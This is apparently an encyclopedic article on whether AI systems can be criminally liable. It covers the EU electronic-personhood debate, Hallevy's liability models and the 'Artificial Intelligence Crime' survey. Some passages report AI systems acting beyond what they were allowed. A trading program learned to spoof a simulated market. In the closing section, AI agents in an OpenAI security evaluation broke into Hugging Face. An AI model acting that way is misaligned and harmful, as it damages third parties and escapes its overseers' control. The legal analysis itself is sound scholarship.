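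The human rights argument is against something the Parliament had not proposed. Delvaux replied on 13 April that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked for an analysis, Agence Europe reported. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was also circular, because it amounted to saying that granting a robot human rights would violate human rights.

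The argument about companies is better, because the Parliament never said who would speak for an electronic person or manage its money. Delvaux told Delcker that a robot would remain "a machine with a human backing it". That answers the signatories but raises Nevejans's earlier question of what the new status would add. Pagallo objected that the signatories' list left out registries, insurance and the *peculium*.

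The most persuasive objection, which is not in the letter, is that legal personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", as Nevejans told Delcker. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who also signed the letter, called the Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape responsibility. A company has less reason to build a safe robot if it can leave the robot to pay for accidents. The Parliament's third option carried the same danger without personhood, because it would have limited the liability of manufacturers who contributed to a fund.

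Some signatories had narrower reasons. The Utrecht academic who wrote the RENFORCE Blog post signed because paragraph 59(f) needed more careful drafting and study. The post points out that even the Game of Life, a simulation with a few simple rules, could count as "taking decisions". At a seminar in Utrecht, Sybe de Vries had also questioned whether the EU had the power to create such legal persons.

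Delvaux herself had doubts. She told Delcker that the Parliament might conclude that electronic personality was not a good idea, and that her main aim had been to start a public debate.

### Official decisions since 2018

The Commission announced its AI strategy on 25 April 2018. It promised ethical guidelines and guidance on how the product liability directive applied to new technology. Pagallo noted that the announcement did not mention electronic personhood. The Commission's expert group on liability reported in 2019 and, according to Agence Europe's *Experts suggest that Commission should limit itself to 'adjustments'*, considered legal personality for robots unnecessary.

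The Parliament changed its position in October 2020. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. In a resolution on intellectual property adopted the same day, it called legal personality for AI inappropriate.

Later European proposals assigned liability to people or companies. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU replaced its product liability directive in 2024. The new version treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after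 9 December 2026. It makes suing the manufacturer of a faulty AI system easier, but victims still have to show a defect, sometimes with the help of legal presumptions. The delivery robot in which nobody could find a fault therefore remains a difficult case.

In the United States, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a bill that would deny AI systems personhood and declare them nonsentient.

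### Hallevy's absence from the European documents

Delvaux does not cite Hallevy in her draft, and neither does Nevejans in her study. The European Parliament's resolution mentions Mary Shelley, Karel Čapek and Isaac Asimov but no legal scholar, and the text of the open letter does not mention Hallevy. Delvaux's working group consulted outside experts whom the draft does not name, so his ideas could have reached the group through them, but nothing in these documents shows that this happened.

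Hallevy is absent because the Parliament chose to begin with civil liability, and its resolution does not propose punishing robots. Nevejans came closest to his subject when she remarked that the draft left out criminal responsibility. She listed difficulties that autonomous robots would cause in criminal law, such as identifying the offender and proving intent. Hallevy had published answers to both problems six years earlier, so this would have been the natural place to cite him.

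### Whether a guilty robot must be a person

Compensation repairs a loss, so it makes little difference to the victim whether the money comes from the wrongdoer or from an insurer who did nothing wrong. Punishment, however, has to fall on the offender. An electronic person could therefore pay compensation for a death without being guilty of anything, and Hallevy's bank-robbing robot could be guilty of murder even if it had no money. Someone could accept Hu's case for convicting certain robots and still reject paragraph 59(f), or the reverse.

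Humans remain liable under Hallevy's models, whereas opponents of the European proposal for electronic persons feared that it would make robots liable instead of their manufacturers.

Hallevy does not make legal personhood a condition of direct liability. Legal personhood does not guarantee criminal liability, since German companies are legal persons but are not criminally liable. Criminal liability does not require full civil rights either, since Roman law classed slaves as property but still punished them for crimes.

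But direct liability does presuppose a limited kind of personhood. Committing a crime means breaching a legal duty, so a robot that can be guilty of one can hold at least one legal duty. It would not need the power to own property or sign contracts, which an electronic person would need to pay its debts.

This is a problem for Hallevy's claim that existing law already covers machines, because a court would have to find that thin status in statutes written for people and companies. Pagallo points out that judges in civil cases often reason by analogy, whereas criminal law follows the principle that there is no crime or punishment without a law. A judge could extend the rules on damages to cover a robot more easily than the definition of murder. King and others also cited the lack of legal personhood as an objection to direct liability. In Idaho or Utah, a prosecutor who charged a robot would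 have to explain how something the state refuses to recognise as a person could be a defendant.

Some scholars have connected the debates over electronic personhood and AI crime. The Ukrainian criminal lawyer Oleksandr Radutniy, in *Criminal Liability of the Artificial Intelligence* (2017), considered whether AI could have legal personality and be the subject of a crime. A legislature that created electronic persons could make them criminally liable in the same statute, so judges would not have to stretch existing law to cover machines. But this approach would mean giving up Hallevy's claim that courts can already convict machines under existing law.

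## The "Artificial Intelligence Crime" survey and later use of the models, 2019–2026

Hallevy's models reached readers outside criminal law through *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), a survey of what computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and roboticists had written about AI's part in crime. The survey appeared online in February 2019 and in print in 2020. It defines an "AI crime" as a criminal act in which AI plays an essential part, and it uses English law to decide what is criminal.

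### How the survey was built

In October 2017 King and colleagues searched the databases Google Scholar, PhilPapers, Scopus, SSRN and Web of Science. A broad search for AI and crime mostly returned articles about using AI to prevent crime or enforce the law, so they took a list of crime areas from *Archbold*, the main reference book for criminal practitioners in the United Kingdom, and searched for each area separately. Every query combined the crime and its synonyms with a term for AI or robots and the word "ethics".

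They then applied three filters. The crime had to be plausible with existing technology, AI had to be essential to it, and domestic law had to prohibit it, which excluded war crimes. Nine of *Archbold*'s areas, including motor vehicle offences and conspiracy, had produced no significant results, and five areas remained.

| Crime area | What the literature connected with AI |
|---|---|
| Commerce, financial markets and insolvency | Market manipulation, price fixing and collusion |
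| Harmful or dangerous drugs | Smuggling by unmanned submarine, sales through social media bots |
| Offences against the person | Harassment by bots and fake videos, torture by interrogation machines |
| Sexual offences | Robots and chatbots that might encourage offenders |
| Theft, fraud, forgery and personation | Automated phishing, cloned profiles and imitated voices |

King and colleagues' search missed some obvious material. They report that homicide is notably absent from the literature on AI crime, but Hallevy's Akron article opens with a killing by a robot, and his 2013 book is titled *When Robots Kill*. Every query included the word "ethics", which may explain the omission, since a criminal lawyer can write about killings by robots without using that word.

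The survey's best evidence that AI crime is possible comes from two experiments. In one, Seymour and Tully trained a system on Twitter users' profiles and past behaviour, and it wrote phishing messages tailored to each person. In the other, Martínez-Miranda and two co-authors let a trading program learn by trial and error in a simulated market. While exploring its options, the program placed false orders that misled other traders, a practice known as spoofing. This made a profit, so the program learned to keep doing it. Market manipulation requires an intention to deceive, and it is hard to say who had one here.

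King and colleagues identify four general threats that cut across the crime areas:

- **Emergence:** a system behaves in more sophisticated ways than its designer expected, as the trading program did.
- **Liability:** a crime may take place without anyone meeting the conditions for guilt.
- **Monitoring:** AI may act too fast, or across too many systems, for investigators to trace a crime to a person.
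- **Psychology:** AI may win people's trust and manipulate them or, more speculatively, make them readier to offend.

The liability threat concerns both elements of a crime. English law requires a voluntary act, and scholars disagree about whether a machine can act voluntarily. Hallevy had already abandoned the voluntariness requirement in his 2015 book. Giannini, in her doctoral dissertation at Florence and Maastricht, *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that he called it a "mongrel requirement" from the past and adds that most Western criminal lawyers still accept it.

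In discussing the mental element, King and colleagues cite Rebecca Williams's evidence to a House of Lords committee. She worried that developers have an incentive not to find out what their machine-learning system is doing, because the less they know, the more easily they can deny liability.

### Four models credited to Hallevy

The survey's section on liability describes four models and cites a single source for the list, Hallevy's 2012 article on unmanned vehicles, but only three of the models are his. The fourth is command responsibility, under which a military officer is liable for crimes by their forces that the officer knew or should have known about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent. For this model, King and colleagues cite Amanda McAllister, who wrote in 2017 about interrogation machines that might learn to torture. Hallevy's restatement, published a few months after the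 survey, still has three models.

Command responsibility is also hard to place among the other models. King and colleagues say its mental standard is knowledge, but an officer who merely should have known of a crime is closer to negligent. They suggest that it might be a type of perpetration-via-another, but that model requires intent, and an officer who failed to notice a crime did not intend it. Command responsibility has more in common with the natural-probable-consequence model. It also risks punishing a superior who does not deserve it, as Danaher illustrated with General Yamashita.

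The survey covers only half of Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model. In the Akron article, the model applies both to a merely careless programmer and to a bank robber who may be guilty of murder because his robot killed someone. King and colleagues describe only people who neither intended the offence nor knew about it, and who negligently or recklessly exposed others to the risk. They omit the bank robber's possible liability for murder, the harshest result in Hallevy's scheme.

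Hallevy's later work makes this omission more serious. Giannini reads his 2015 book as leaving pure carelessness to the ordinary law of negligence and reserving the model for "unplanned developments of a planned delinquent event". If she is right, the survey kept the half of the model, covering pure carelessness, that Hallevy had come to think unnecessary. But he was inconsistent, because in the same book he suggests that the model may apply to a programmer who had no criminal plan but whose medical system misdiagnosed a patient, who then died.

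The survey is more faithful to Hallevy on perpetration-via-another and adds a suggestion from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Designers could build machines that refuse criminal orders unless the person deploying them explicitly overrides the refusal. A prosecutor could then use the override as evidence of intent.

### The survey's case against convicting machines

King and colleagues reject direct liability, at least for now. Their most basic objection is that AI systems have no legal personality, so no court can hold one liable. They accept that a court might attribute a mental state to a machine, as it attributes an employee's to a company, but the machine would still have to be a legal person. A legislature could change this, but the objection still counts against Hallevy because he claims that current law is enough.

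They also deny that machines have mental states. In their view, a computer connects symbols only to other symbols, and any meaning comes from the people who operate it. If so, a robot's sensors and processor never give it knowledge in Hallevy's sense, which includes understanding. This argument applies to all computers, however well they perform, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that understanding means using information well.

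King and colleagues also make Hallevy's position sound milder than it is. They quote his claim that analysis by AI systems parallels human understanding, and explain it through Dennett's idea that one may, for practical purposes, treat an agent *as if* it had mental states. Hallevy goes further, arguing that a machine can actually meet the legal definition of knowledge. The difference would matter in a trial, where a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant actually had the required intent.

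The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt raised a further objection in 2008, arguing that a defendant must be able to contest the charge and that punishment is otherwise mere discipline. Her objection has dated somewhat, since a modern language model can at least produce a defence, though it is an open question whether the model would be defending itself.

The survey's last objection is that blaming a machine would let off the engineers, users and companies behind it, and so weaken deterrence. King and colleagues direct this at a system where only the AI is liable. Hallevy never proposed such a system, but the objection is still reasonable as a prediction about how prosecutors and the public would behave.

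As an alternative, King and colleagues turn to a proposal by Floridi, a co-author of the survey, to hold responsible all the people and companies that contributed to a bad outcome, even if none of them was at fault. Civil courts already do something similar with defective products. Criminal convictions are harder to justify this way, and the survey includes Williams's reply that a guilty mind is central to the law's right to censure anyone.

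### Downloads, translations and Giannini's three camps

By June 2026, readers had downloaded Hallevy's 2019 restatement 1,947 times from SSRN, an online repository for academic papers, and viewed its abstract 5,712 times. These figures indicate interest, not agreement. They also exclude readers of the Akron article and the books, the works other scholars usually cite.

The translations also suggest a wide readership. Besides Fincan's Turkish version, Hallevy mentions Chinese translations of his articles. A Sofia University journal published his Akron article under a Bulgarian title, on a page dated August 2025.

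Giannini gives the strongest statement of his standing. She calls Hallevy "the predecessor of almost all discussions on AI criminal liability" and sorts the scholars who followed into three camps:

- **Expansionists** want radical changes to the elements of criminal liability, direct punishment of AI, or both. She places Hallevy here with Hu, Christina Mulligan and the German scholar Lasse Quarck.
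- **Moderates** include Abbott and Sarch, as well as Mihailis Diamantis, who works on the liability of companies for automated decisions.
- **Skeptics** include Pagallo, Peter Asaro, Gless and colleagues, and a group of Italian scholars.

Hallevy is an unusual expansionist. He says the elements of liability need no change, and he belongs in this camp only because he would punish machines. Abbott and Sarch reject punishing AI, but Giannini counts them as moderates because they think a coherent theory could justify it.

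Hallevy's work came earlier, so "predecessor" is accurate, but later scholars did not necessarily build on it. Neither Gless and colleagues nor Danaher cited him. Giannini limited her review to works in English, Italian and German, so it offers little evidence of how scholars in Turkey, China or Ukraine received his work.

Her reading of the 2015 book shows Hallevy conceding that retribution and deterrence would be useless against robots, though they could still work against the humans involved. For machines he kept incapacitation and rehabilitation, and by rehabilitation he meant further machine learning that leads to better decisions. The concession is sensible, but it makes punishing a robot look much like repairing it, and it weakens his earlier case for suspended sentences, which work only through deterrence.

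### How later writers cite Hallevy

Many writers use the models as a checklist of possible defendants. Feldman's *Killer cars* (2019) applied them to self-driving vehicles. Direct liability means prosecuting the car, and perpetration-via-another means prosecuting the user, the manufacturer or the software company. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, the defendant is whoever should have foreseen the result. Feldman's list fixes a weakness in the original, which names only programmers and users. Kim had complained that Hallevy overlooked hardware manufacturers, and that tracing each line of code to one programmer would be a monumental task.

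The 2021 article in Bar News is also structured around the three models and calls Hallevy's work among the more influential in the field. It applies the models to Australian law, where perpetration-via-another becomes the doctrine of innocent agency. The natural-probable-consequence model becomes something like manslaughter by criminal negligence, which applies when someone's conduct falls so far below a reasonable standard that it deserves punishment as a crime. The article mentions the American rule about accomplices but bases the Australian equivalent of the model on negligence, and it also omits the bank robber example.

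Bar News then raises a problem that Hallevy's definitions do not solve. Even if a machine could have a guilty mind, a prosecutor would have to prove it to the criminal standard, and it can be impossible to work out how a system trained on huge amounts of data reached a decision. A court applying Hallevy's definitions may therefore be unable to tell whether a machine-learning system meets them.

Other writers treat Hallevy's position as the main one to argue against. In a 2022 critique of his models, Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam call the Akron article seminal but note how badly a guilty machine fits traditional principles such as the capacity for culpability. Giannini reports that Pagallo and Woodrow Barfield, in a 2020 textbook, use the phrase "à la Hallevy" for positions that humanise AI systems.

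Some citations are looser. Giannini and Kwik, in a 2023 article on negligence and autonomous vehicles, write that legislatures have begun to introduce measures to deal with harm caused by AI, citing only Hallevy's 2012 article on unmanned vehicles. According to Bar News, he argued there that a driverless vehicle could in theory have mens rea and should not be exempt from criminal liability. That argument concerns what the law could already do, so it is poor evidence that legislatures later acted. The survey's fourth model is a similar but more serious mistake, because it changes what readers think he proposed.

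Recent articles tend to begin by doubting that traditional criminal law can deal with AI-related offences, a doubt Hallevy did not share. Sachoulidou (2024) raises the question in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability: A Call for Action*. Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that autonomous systems destabilise doctrines based on human intent and voluntary action. Schultz finds thirteen areas in which AI creates new crimes or reshapes old ones, including deepfakes, cyberattacks and election manipulation. The survey had five, although the two lists divide crime differently.

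### The models applied to the Hugging Face break-in

The following application is the author's own, not Hallevy's. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For this application, the author assumes that nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen.

On that assumption, perpetration-via-another does not apply. It requires a human who intended the offence, and an evaluator who asks agents to attack a test target does not intend an attack on another company. Hallevy also excludes from this model offences that the system was not designed to commit.

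The natural-probable-consequence model looks more promising, but it probably fails too. Its harsher form requires a criminal plan, and a company testing its own model's hacking skills does not have one. Under its milder form, a court can convict a careless evaluator only of an offence for which negligence is enough, and hacking usually is not one. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional or knowing access. Proof that OpenAI's staff should have foreseen the break-in would therefore not be enough to support a hacking charge against them.

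There is a fair case that the agents are guilty under Hallevy's definitions. They carried out the intrusion, and they could take in information about the systems they attacked and use it to pursue a goal. It is less clear that they knew they had no permission, which a prosecutor would have to establish from records of their activity. Agents that helped others could also be liable. Giannini illustrates Hallevy's rules with a system that programs a second system to hack a computer. If the second system then uses the access to commit fraud, the first is also liable for the fraud under the natural-probable-consequence model.

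Direct liability fails at the punishment stage. Hallevy had in mind a robot that a court could identify and switch off, but AI agents are often temporary copies of one underlying model. Deleting a copy that has finished its work would not prevent further offences, and while deleting the model would stop it from offending again, OpenAI and its customers would bear the loss.

California filed a civil suit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability is also the test in Hallevy's natural-probable-consequence model, but a civil court can hold OpenAI responsible without deciding whether anyone, human or machine, is guilty of hacking.
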